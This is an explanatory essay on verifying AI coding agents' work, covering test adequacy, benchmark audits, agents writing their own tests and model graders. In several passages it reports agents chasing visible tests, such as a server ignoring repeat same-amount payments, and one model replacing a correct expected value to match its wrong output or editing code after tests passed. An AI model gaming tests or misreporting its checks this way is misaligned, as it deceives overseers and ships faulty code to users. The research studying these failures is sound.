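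Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Their employer sells verification services and so benefits from this argument, but the payment example supports it. They discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a software toolkit and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. The bugs were real, but finding them did not establish that the rest of the toolkit was correct. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but complains that people use "formally verified" for many different guarantees. In an agent loop, it is therefore useful to ask which property the checker accepted and under which assumptions.

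### Tests that check too little

Most loops rely on tests, which check only a sample of a program's behaviour and can easily miss faults. Mutation analysis estimates how well a test suite detects faults. A tool makes copies of the program, inserts one small fault in each, and runs the suite on every copy. The mutation score is the share of inserted faults that make at least one test fail.

Suppose the shop deliberately introduces four faults into the payment fix. It first runs only the agent's test, then adds two more tests. One resends a request after an hour and checks that there is no new charge. The other sends two purchases whose identifiers differ only in the last character and checks that there are two charges.

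| Planted fault | Agent's test alone | With the two extra tests |
|---|---|---|
| Server never stores identifiers | Caught | Caught |
| Server forgets identifiers after a minute | Missed | Caught |
| Server ignores every request after the first | Missed | Caught |
| Server compares only the first eight characters | Missed | Caught |
| **Mutation score** | **25%** | **100%** |

A more common measure is coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. The agent's single test may execute every line of the fix, yet it catches only one fault in four. Sion and April cite earlier research that found coverage only weakly related to a suite's effectiveness once suite size was held constant. They also cite other work in which catching planted faults correlated with catching real ones.

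A perfect mutation score does not mean that the tests' expected results are right. The three tests together score 100%, but the flawed fix still passes them because all of them rely on a retry carrying its old identifier. The score can also understate how good a test suite is, since some planted changes don't affect behaviour and no test could catch them.

Lu and colleagues test their graders with whole submissions instead of small faults. Each FrontierCode task's author first tries to get a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution past the grader, then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it.

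### Tests that require more than the specification

False alarms of that second kind were common in SWE-bench Verified, one of the field's most widely used benchmarks. OpenAI selected its 500 problems in 2024 from 1,699 SWE-bench problems. Three experts reviewed each of the 1,699, partly to remove unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a new audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these.

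An audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems it examined. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular implementation. For example, one task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that used a different one failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description had left out. One such task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

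OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to about 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI, a research group, had confidently put the share at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI had recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after a similar audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% broken. The problems included tests that were too lax as well as tests that were too strict. The engineers chose low coverage, where an incomplete fix can pass, as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

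Flawed tests matter more as agents improve. Suppose 5% of tasks have tests that no fair solution can pass. Those tests account for one in eight failures by an agent that fails 40% of all tasks, but half the failures by an agent that fails 10%. In a loop, such a test sends correct work back every time, until the agent runs out of rounds or changes good code to pass it.

Liu and colleagues found the same problem in their own verifiers. While building and auditing ReviveBench's 23 tasks, they logged 28 defects, of which 24 caused correct work to be rejected and 2 caused wrong work to be accepted. They had first blamed the model for all but one of the defects.

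Solving each case exactly as the specification prescribed and measuring the error exposed some of the defects. Four of the permitted error margins were smaller than the prescribed method could achieve. Other defects emerged when separate solutions agreed with each other but not with the reference answer. For instance, three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that differed from the reference, which included a scale factor that the specification never defined. Such agreement was only a reason to investigate, because in another case four solutions agreed on a figure that differed from the reference, and the reference was right.

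Of the two defects that let wrong work pass, one was in the fluid-dynamics task and the other was a rule that gave full marks for passing 90% of cases. Under that rule, a set of 13 circuit designs passed even though the verifier had proved one wrong. A 90% threshold may suit approximate measurements, but a single proven error should fail the work.

The ratio of 24 to 2 does not show that verifiers are usually too strict, because people investigate a surprising failure but have no reason to look at a wrong answer that passes. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified has the same bias, since it covered only problems that a model often failed. To find wrong answers that a verifier accepted, somebody has to examine work that passed.

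### When the loop optimises towards the tests

If a loop stops when the tests pass, passing them becomes the agent's target. Many incorrect programs would also pass, and each retry gives the agent another chance to produce one. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because an agent that fixes only what each failing test reports will gradually fit its code to those tests.

Sion and April measure the result with the evaluation gap, the share of work that passes the visible tests minus the share that passes hidden tests drawn from the same specification:

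evaluation gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Suppose an agent attempts 100 changes to the payment system. Ninety pass the visible tests and 65 pass the hidden ones, so the gap is 25 points. The miss rate, the share of wrong changes that the visible tests accept, is much higher. If the hidden tests are accurate and all 65 correct changes also passed the visible tests, then the visible tests accepted 25 of the 35 wrong changes, or 71%.

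Sion and April cite SpecBench, a benchmark on which leading coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests but failed hidden tests that combined several features. The gap between the two pass rates grew with the size of the code.

A gap between visible and hidden test results can arise even if the agent hasn't optimised for the visible tests, because those tests were thin or the hidden ones are unfairly strict. One way to separate these causes is to measure the gap on the agent's first submissions and again after it has repaired its work against the visible tests. If the gap widens from 10 points to 25, the repairs have made a pass on the visible tests less informative. Hidden tests can lose their value in the same way if the loop sends their results back and retries until they pass, because the agent is then optimising for them too.

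Training data can also make a pass weaker evidence of programming skill. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning contained information from the release notes of the version that introduced the parameter, so passing showed knowledge of the project's history as well as programming skill.

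### Passing tests and mergeable code

Even accurate tests cover only part of what a project needs from a change. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, studied how much the rest matters. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 patches that AI agents had written for three of the SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. As a baseline, they also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of those.

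After adjusting for that baseline, METR found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across five models, the benchmark's pass rate averaged 24 percentage points above the adjusted merge rate.

Of the half of passing patches that the maintainers rejected, some failed to solve the issue or broke other code, but others were rejected for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests did not check. The agents also could not respond to the review, whereas human contributors usually can. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the share of passing patches rejected may differ for current agents.

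The maintainers also reviewed a small sample of failing patches and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid patch on only 1 of 27 issues. OpenAI's audit found unfair tests more often, probably because it examined problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have them. METR's sample is also too small to give a precise rate.

FrontierCode, from the coding company Cognition, tries to grade everything that goes into a decision to merge code. Maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop a merge, and less important points of quality. Ordinary tests check behaviour, commands run the project's build and style checks, and limits on which files and how many lines can change keep the agent from rewriting unrelated code. Language models judge readability and design and sometimes adapt a test to a solution's function names, so the overall grade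 is not purely deterministic.

One of its tasks asks for a function that all warning messages must go through. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and the remaining lines straight to the error stream. The output is currently the same as if every line went through the function, so a test of the output passes. The maintainer made this a blocker because if someone later changes where the function sends its messages, the remaining lines will still go to the error stream.

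Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and stricter criteria than the previous version. When it launched in October, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on that version. The score is a weighted total of quality criteria, and any solution that fails a blocker gets zero, so a score of 45.5% does not mean that maintainers would merge 45.5% of the model's work.

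The new version also grades thoroughness, meaning requirements that an agent should infer even though the task never states them. If the task describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, the agent has to fix both. This resembles the fault OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests checked behaviour that nobody had described. The difference is whether a careful engineer could infer the requirement from the task and the existing code. A test that requires a particular function name for the fix doesn't meet that standard. A payment test that uses the shop's real phone app does, because the specification covers every retry and the app's code shows that each retry gets a new identifier.

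## When the agent writes its own tests

Every deterministic check depends on someone deciding what the right result is. In many agent loops, the agent decides this itself. It writes the code, writes tests for the code, and reports that the tests pass.

### How code and tests come to agree

Suppose the shop changes its phone app so that a retry carries the same identifier as the original attempt, then asks the agent to repair the server again. The specification is still that retrying a payment must never create a second transaction. The agent interprets "retry" as a repeated request within one login session, so it makes the server keep a list of identifiers for each session and compare each new request only with the list for its own session.

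The agent then writes tests. One logs in, sends a payment, drops the connection and sends the payment again. Others wait an hour before retrying, or retry ten times. Each test produces a single charge. But when a customer's phone dies during a payment, the customer has to log in again, which starts a new session. The app resends the payment, and the server finds an empty list and charges the customer twice.

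Sion and April describe the general pattern. An agent interprets the specification, then derives both the code and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the code and the tests can agree with each other while both contradict the specification. Passing these tests shows that the agent applied its interpretation consistently, but not that the interpretation was right.

### Misreading, chasing the tests and testing too little

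Sion and April distinguish this shared misreading from two other failures that also end with passing tests.

When an agent loop repairs its work against tests the agent can see, the agent may aim to pass the tests rather than meet the requirement. Suppose a shop gives the agent a test that repeats a payment after five seconds and checks that the customer is charged only once. After several failed attempts, the agent makes the server ignore any payment of the same amount within ten seconds, even though it may have understood the requirement. The test passes, but a customer who buys two coffees in quick succession pays for only one.

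In the other, the code is right but the tests cover only what the agent thought of. Suppose the agent correctly links identifiers to the customer's account but never tests a retry after a new login. Later, another agent moves the identifiers into session storage to make the server faster. All the tests still pass, but the double charges return. Of the three failures, only this one appeared in Sion and April's own small study, where the agent's code linked identifiers to the user every time but its tests never checked this. Their specification explicitly required the link, which may be why the agent never misread that rule.

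Planted faults and hidden tests can both miss a shared misreading of the specification if the hidden tests assume the same meaning of "retry". Finding it requires someone who reads the specification differently, or an expected result that doesn't depend on the agent's reading.

### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Having someone else write the tests helps only to the extent that the two authors make different mistakes. Software engineers studied a similar problem decades ago, with whole programs instead of tests. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification. All the versions run on each input, and the system uses the majority answer.

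The method can greatly reduce failures if the versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail on 1 input in 1,000. The vote can be wrong only if at least two fail together, which independent versions would do on about 3 inputs in a million. But if half of each version's failures are on inputs that make all three fail, the vote can be wrong on at least 500 inputs in a million, which at best halves the failure rate of a single version.

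Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and each version ran on a million test inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reported that the versions were extremely reliable individually, but that several versions failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. The 1986 paper rejected the independence assumption, but Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, quotes its conclusion as applying to "the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment".

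The result started a long dispute. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, argues that the development process has to promote independence, through isolation rules that keep the teams apart and diversity requirements that push them to write different programs. On this view, coinciding failures are a reason to separate the teams more strictly. The experimenters replied that advocates had made independence the method's central conjecture and had even suggested combining versions that nobody had verified individually. A team that relies on the vote instead of verifying each version needs to know whether that conjecture holds.

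Another dispute was over whether imperfect independence matters. Les Hatton, a software researcher, argued that a developer who can afford several versions should build them anyway, because the combination is likely to be more reliable than one program. Critics answered that his analysis depends on voting's advantage continuing to grow as the individual versions improve, and that data from other experiments cast doubt on this. After further experiments, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the issue debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

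Cost mostly confined N-version programming to safety-critical systems, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with multiple versions again.

The 1986 experiment shows that programmers who work separately may still make the same mistakes. It doesn't show how much mistakes overlap on other problems, or that a second version is worthless. An agent that writes both code and tests has less protection against shared mistakes than those programmers had, because it writes the tests from the same interpretation of the task as the code, usually in the same conversation.

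### Tests written after faulty code

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) measured how faulty code affects the tests a model writes afterwards. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote ten solutions to each task in three Python programming benchmarks. The researchers discarded solutions that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. From the rest, they kept the solution to each task that failed the fewest tests, and the models then wrote their own tests. A test counted as detecting the fault only if it failed on the faulty code and passed on a correct solution.

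Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a new conversation from the task description alone. All five models showed this gap, which ranged from 8 to 18 points. In a related comparison, giving a model the task description as well as the code added only about 2 points over the code alone, so the models seem to rely mainly on the code once they can see it. Asking them to summarise the code first, reason step by step or double-check their tests did not close the gap.

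Tests written with the code in view probably detected fewer faults because they expected the wrong results. Coverage was about the same with and without the code. The prompt that asked for double-checking nearly doubled the number of tests from Claude Haiku 4.5, but they still did not match the tests written from the description alone. The description-only tests often reached fewer of the inputs on which the faulty code went wrong, yet they detected more faults. Konstantinou and colleagues infer that tests written with the code in view often ran the faulty case but expected the wrong answer, though they did not check the expected results directly.

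Even at the higher detection rate, three in four faults go undetected. Suppose 20% of an agent's fixes are wrong and its tests accept every correct one. If the tests detect 14% of the wrong fixes, about 18% of the fixes that pass are still wrong. If they detect 25%, about 16% are. The study selected faults that were hard to detect, and most of its models were small, so a typical agent's tests should detect more faults.

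### Failures that passed the agent's own checks

An agent that can run its tests and revise them might correct some of these mistakes. *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that writes tests before code and then revises both for up to ten rounds. The agent filled in 455 missing functions in eight Python projects, and the projects' own tests, which were hidden from it, were used to check its code. It got 99 functions wrong with GPT-5-mini, 42 with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 185 with a smaller Qwen model.

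In most of these failures, the code passed the agent's own tests. Some tests were too weak to tell wrong code from correct code, and others expected results that the correct code did not produce. The agent rarely broke correct code to satisfy a wrong test or dropped a valid test to protect wrong code. Such cases made up at most 8% of the failures with any model. Yu and colleagues conclude that the main problem was the agent's limited understanding of the task and the project.

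Agents also test the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 61 development tasks based on real projects. Their benchmark, FeatureLoop (unrelated to FeatureArc), adds requirements in stages and reports failures to the agent as a user would. Of 732 runs, 263 failed. In 198 of those (75.3%), the agent either left out a relevant check of what the user would do or checked a substitute, such as a helper function or a stub (a simple stand-in for a real component). In one example, an agent's test of an internal merge routine passed while the live service kept its old behaviour. For the payment fix, the equivalent mistake would be to test the function that looks up identifiers without ever sending a payment through the app.

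Feng and colleagues examined only failed runs in this way, and agents in successful runs may have skipped the same checks, so the figure does not show how much these omissions raised the risk of failure. Only 113 of the 733 stages that failed at first and received an external report became fully correct within two revisions. An agent that keeps testing a substitute may not be able to tell whether its repair has reached the user.

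*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) gives the most direct count of shared errors. Six models worked on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, in which a program divides a structure into small pieces to calculate how it bends or moves. The models worked in two harnesses and could run and revise their code before submitting it. Across 1,020 runs, 249 submissions failed an independent evaluation. Three language models labelled the weaknesses in the agents' own checks, with several labels allowed per submission, and a fourth settled the 145 cases where they disagreed.

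| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of failed submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Left out relevant cases | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver only on a regular cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Relied on general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 accepted a solver partly because a matrix was symmetric |
| Shared an assumption or error with the code | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading in its code and expected results |
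| Changed the test, or its interpretation, to fit the code | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna edited a formula after its tests passed and submitted it unchecked |
| Allowed too large an error | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna's tolerance exceeded the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass |

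Shared errors appeared in 71 failed submissions, about 7% of all runs. They were much less common here than tests that covered too little, perhaps because each task's detailed specification left less room for misreading. The labelling models disagreed on more than half of the submissions, so the exact shares are uncertain.

### Writing the tests first

In test-driven development, programmers write the tests before the code. This keeps mistakes in the code from influencing the tests and forces programmers to decide in advance what the program should do.

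Yu and colleagues found that asking a model to design test cases before writing code raised its success rate on 224 programming problems by 0.6 to 1.7 points over the same prompt without that step. Their full agent gained 6 to 17 points over a simple coding agent on the missing functions, but it also revised its work over several rounds, so writing tests first explains only part of that gain.

The payment example suggests that writing the tests before the code would have only a small effect. An agent that takes "retry" to mean a repeat within one session will write tests for a single session in either order, because it misreads the word before it writes the tests or the code.

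Yu and colleagues found that their agent did worse with every model when it could not revise its first tests, because some of them were wrong. Sion and April instead want a separate verifier to write tests and freeze them before seeing the code. Tests that the agent can revise help it develop the program, but they are weaker evidence that the finished program works because the agent can adjust them to match the code. A loop can let the agent revise its own tests while the evaluator runs a separate set that the agent cannot change.

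### Deriving the tests from an approved specification

Sion and April propose a Verification Contract, which lists, for each requirement, what must be demonstrated before release and what evidence would be enough. An agent may draft the contract, but a person approves it before any code exists. The verifier then writes tests from the specification, the contract and the program's public interface, without seeing the code behind it. If the specification is unclear, the contract records an open question so that nobody settles it silently.

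For the shop, one such question would be whether a payment resent after a new login counts as a retry. Anyone who knows the business could answer in seconds, and the answer would show which test is missing.

Someone still has to notice the questions a specification leaves open. In 3 of 5 runs in Sion and April's study, a tester that worked from the specification alone asked whether an empty identifier was valid. No tester asked whether an administrator could read other people's documents, although this is the open question in Sion and April's own sample contract. They gave testers the specification directly, with no contract and no human approval, so the study did not test that part of their proposal.

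Hamdi and colleagues tried a related arrangement, again without human approval. One agent wrote the program, and another wrote tests from the task description. The tester could run the compiled program but not read its source, and only the tester could approve a submission. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 took turns in the two roles. The testers approved 170 submissions, of which 16 failed the independent evaluation. When the same two models worked alone and could not run any code, 26 of their 170 answers were wrong. The experiment did not include either model working alone with the ability to run code, so some of the improvement may come from running and revising the code.

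### Expected results from outside the agent

A test is more informative if its expected result does not depend on the agent's interpretation of the task. The shop could replay recorded traffic from real phones, including payments resent after a new login, and compare the charges with the card company's records. The traffic would include the case of the customer with the flat battery even if nobody had thought of it.

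In scientific computing, exact solutions and physical laws can serve the same purpose. In one of Hamdi and colleagues' runs, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that calculates how an elastic material deforms. Its first version matched a known exact solution almost perfectly, but GPT-6 Astra, the tester, found failures when it tried other loads and shapes. One test moved the whole boundary by the same distance, which should move every interior point equally, but one ended up in the wrong place. Fable traced this to an incorrect derivative, and its third version passed all 27 of the tester's checks and the independent evaluation.

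A correct reference value is not enough if it covers only an easy case. A physical law covers more cases, but many wrong programs can satisfy it, as GLM-5.2's symmetric matrix shows. References can also be wrong, as the foreign-currency figures in ReviveBench were. For much ordinary software, no outside answer exists until somebody decides what the program should do.

### A written specification or another reviewer

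Zietsman (2026) argues that an executable specification does more to check an agent's work than review by a second model, which many teams use. An executable specification is a set of requirements written as scenarios that a program can run, such as "given a list of ten items and a page size of five, the second page contains items six to ten". A reviewer that receives only the code has to rely on its general knowledge to judge what the code should do. If that knowledge doesn't include a rule the code must follow, wrong code can look reasonable.

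Zietsman tested this in three small experiments, each using five short functions with one planted bug apiece. Models reviewed every function five times without a specification. In the first experiment, Claude caught textbook bugs, such as off-by-one errors, every time. In the second, the bugs broke field-specific conventions, and Claude never noticed that one function interpolated interest rates by the wrong method.

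In the third experiment, four models reviewed functions from fields such as aviation and medicine, and caught the bug in 57 of 100 reviews. None caught a violation of a medical coding rule. One function swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude defended the swapped figures as the official rule in all five of its reviews. The scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments.

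This comparison heavily favours the scenarios. Their author knew where each bug was and wrote a scenario to catch it, while the reviewers never received the rule. In an early run of the second experiment, comments in the code happened to state the conventions, and the reviewer checked the code against them, so Zietsman removed the comments. The experiments therefore support giving the evaluator the rule in writing, but they don't show that a program applies a written rule better than a model does. Zietsman acknowledges that a proper test would compare reviewers with and without the specification, on bugs that occurred naturally.

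An executable specification can contain the misreading, just as a formal one can. If the shop's approved scenario covers only retries within one session, the faulty server passes it every time.

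## Review by a second model

A fixed set of scenarios tests only the cases its author wrote down. A model grader can compare the code with the specification and find a case that no scenario covers, such as a customer who logs in again before retrying. How often it finds such cases depends on its task and the material it has access to.

### How a model grader works

A program gives the second model a prompt containing the work and the instructions or rubric, sometimes with reference material such as an example of a good answer or a company policy. Some graders can also use tools to open files, run the code or write tests. The model's response contains a verdict, a score or a list of findings, which the program extracts and returns to the loop.

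The simplest design scores one piece of work on its own. This suits a loop, which usually has one candidate at a time, but the grader needs a clear standard for what is good enough. Another design compares two candidates and picks the better one. If the shop's agent produced two payment fixes, this grader could rank them, but if both were wrong, the one it picked would still charge customers twice.

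A grader can also mark work against a reference. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gave models a question from the Thai bar exam, the official answer, the examiners' grading regulation and a student's essay. Each model returned one of eight tiers, a score within that tier's range, and a paragraph citing the sections of law that decided the grade.

In the last common design, the reviewing model looks for defects. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Code Review feature runs several agents in parallel on a change, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step filters out false alarms by checking the findings against how the code actually behaves. The system then merges duplicates, ranks the findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines. A change may still contain defects even if the agents find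 none.

A model given a rubric may not base its overall verdict on it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, had four models compare answers on five criteria, including correctness and style, and then give an overall verdict. The five scores did not explain 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts, or about 90% of the variation in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning mode off. These models are old, so current graders may follow a rubric more closely. A loop can avoid the problem by asking for a verdict on each criterion and combining them with a program.

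### Position, length and confident style

When a grader compares two answers, their order can affect the result. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of answers in both orders. Without position bias, the first answer would win half the time. Its share of wins differed from half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B.

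A grader with a low average position bias can still reverse many verdicts when the order of the answers is swapped. If it judges 100 pairs in both orders and picks whichever answer comes first in 20 pairs and whichever comes second in another 20, its average bias is zero, even though its verdict depended on order in 40 pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted such reversals for four models that had to choose between two summaries. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B and 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Summaries of similar quality probably produce more reversals than a right answer paired with a wrong one would.

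Running the grader again with the answers in the same order does not reveal position bias. Two of the models that Norman and colleagues tested gave almost identical verdicts on every run and still strongly favoured one position. The usual remedy is to run the grader in both orders and declare a tie if the verdicts disagree. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three other models gained less.

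Evidence is mixed on whether graders favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 models. Soumik tested pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. Llama 3.3 70B favoured the longer version by 44 points, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter one by 12. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that when people rated two answers as equal but the grader preferred one, the grader chose the longer answer 69% of the time. Length may therefore matter mostly when the answers are close in quality, an effect that an average over all pairs can hide.

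Style can matter more than either. Soumik gave five models the same content as plain prose and with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points. Four of them favoured the formatted version by 40 to 76 points, and the fifth, GPT-4o, favoured it by 10. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version only 57% of the time.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested the effect of making one candidate's wording more assertive. With an ordinary prompt, this shifted 4% to 11% of the outcome probability towards that candidate, depending on the model. The most resistant prompt design kept the shift to 2% or less. *JudgeProfile* (2026) ranked dozens of traits by how well they predicted a grader's preference, and assertiveness came first, well above verbosity. This is only a correlation, and graders may have preferred assertive answers because they were also better.

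Position bias cannot affect a grader that scores a single payment fix, but writing style can still affect the score, because the agent usually writes the summary and comments that come with the code. Leaving out the summary removes one source of style bias.

### BOBA-Bench: ten models review finished code

Cuadron and Gupta tested whether a second agent could catch the mistakes that spoil long chains of requests. They took 109 wrong implementations from each of ten models' unattended runs and paired each one with a correct implementation that the same model had written for the same request in another attempt. Each of the ten models then reviewed all 2,180 implementations, for a total of 21,800 reviews.

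Every review started in a fresh container, and nothing in the project's history identified the author. The reviewer did not have the hidden tests, but it could write and run its own within limits of 60 model calls and 45 minutes of tool time. It then had to accept, reject or abstain.

The reviewers were right 53% of the time. Half of the items were wrong, so accepting everything would have scored 50%.

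| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | J | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 7.8% | 0.15 | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.9% | 2.8% | 0.08 | 9.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 1.2% | 0.05 | 6.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 41.5% | 0.04 | 12.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.4% | 3.5% | 0.04 | 6.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.8% | 1.6% | 0.03 | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 58.4% | 0.01 | 8.6% |
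| GPT-6.1 | 41.6% | 57.1% | 0.01 | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 94.4% | 1.2% | 0.01 | 3.9% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 90.5% | 1.2% | −0.02 | 3.7% |

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three GPT models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code, but still accepted 40% to 55% of the wrong code. The last column gives the share of pairs in which the reviewer rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one. GPT-6 Astra did this for 8.6% of pairs but did the reverse almost as often, so its J is close to zero. Abstentions lower J, which is why GLM-5.3-Flash scores below zero.

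Letting reviewers run tests did not solve the problem. The reviewer's tests ran and exercised the code in 94% to 98% of reviews, but they failed the wrong version and passed the correct one for only 2% to 13% of pairs. An earlier experiment suggests why strict reviewers reject so much good code. Four models wrote test suites from the specification alone, and only 30% to 56% of the suites passed the project developers' correct implementation.

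Most submissions in a real chain are correct, so the reviewer rejects more correct submissions than wrong ones. If Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 1,000 changes, of which 50 were wrong, it would reject 11 or 12 of the wrong changes and 74 of the correct ones at the rates in the table.

The wrong implementations in the experiment were ones that an agent had already tested and submitted as finished, so obvious mistakes were rare. The figures are therefore a good guide to the conditional miss rate, but they understate how well these models would review a rough draft. Some of the implementations counted as wrong may also have been acceptable, because flawed hidden tests probably caused about one in six of the benchmark's recorded failures. If a sixth of them were actually correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 accepted all of those, it would still have accepted 72% of the rest.

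The reviewers also worked alone and gave a single verdict, without specialised roles or a separate step to verify findings. They had no reference implementation or user to ask. The experiment therefore shows that a current model with a test environment is a poor final check on finished code, but a review with more useful information could do better.

### Where model review does better

Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company runs its multi-agent reviewer on nearly every pull request (a proposed code change). The share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, and the tool does not approve changes.

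These figures suggest that the findings are usually worth reading, but they don't show how many bugs the reviewer misses. The 1% figure also depends on engineers investigating each finding and marking those that are wrong. BOBA-Bench tested the harder judgment of whether the whole change was correct. A reviewer can raise many valid points and still overlook the mistake that breaks the feature.

Other companies measure how developers respond to comments. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) cites a deployment at the appliance maker Beko in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) cites a rate near 40% for a Google tool that enforces written best practices. *iCodeReviewer* (2025) reports that developers on one production line accepted more than 70% of its security reviewer's comments,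 while acceptance on another line remained low. But a developer can close a comment without fixing the defect, and these rates exclude defects that received no comment. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% of developers said that AI review comments were incomplete at least half the time.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) directly measured what a model grader missed when it reviewed a deployed agent that handles customers' transactions. The grader caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Operators would therefore learn very little about how often the agent fails from a dashboard showing almost no flagged conversations.

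Graders do much better when they compare two answers and one is objectively right. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 such comparisons in areas including mathematics and coding, Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 96.4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 95.6%, compared with 66.7% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The grader has to pick the better of two answers and can look for the difference between them, whereas a BOBA-Bench reviewer saw one implementation at a time. JudgeBench dates from 2025, so its wrong answers may also be easier to spot than current agents' mistakes.

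A model that does well on one kind of comparison may not do well on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th of the 21 models at matching human preferences in conversation but 20th on JudgeBench.

### What a grader has to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested how much a grader's accuracy depends on the material it receives. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not contain enough information. A grader that received only this answer reported no problems in three runs. When it also received the passages, its output noted that one gave a price per square foot.

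The same happened across a benchmark of 1,100 claims, which three graders checked with and without the source documents. Their J was between 0.13 and 0.17 without the documents and between 0.55 and 0.59 with them. Access to the documents affected J far more than the choice of grader did, even though the most expensive grader cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

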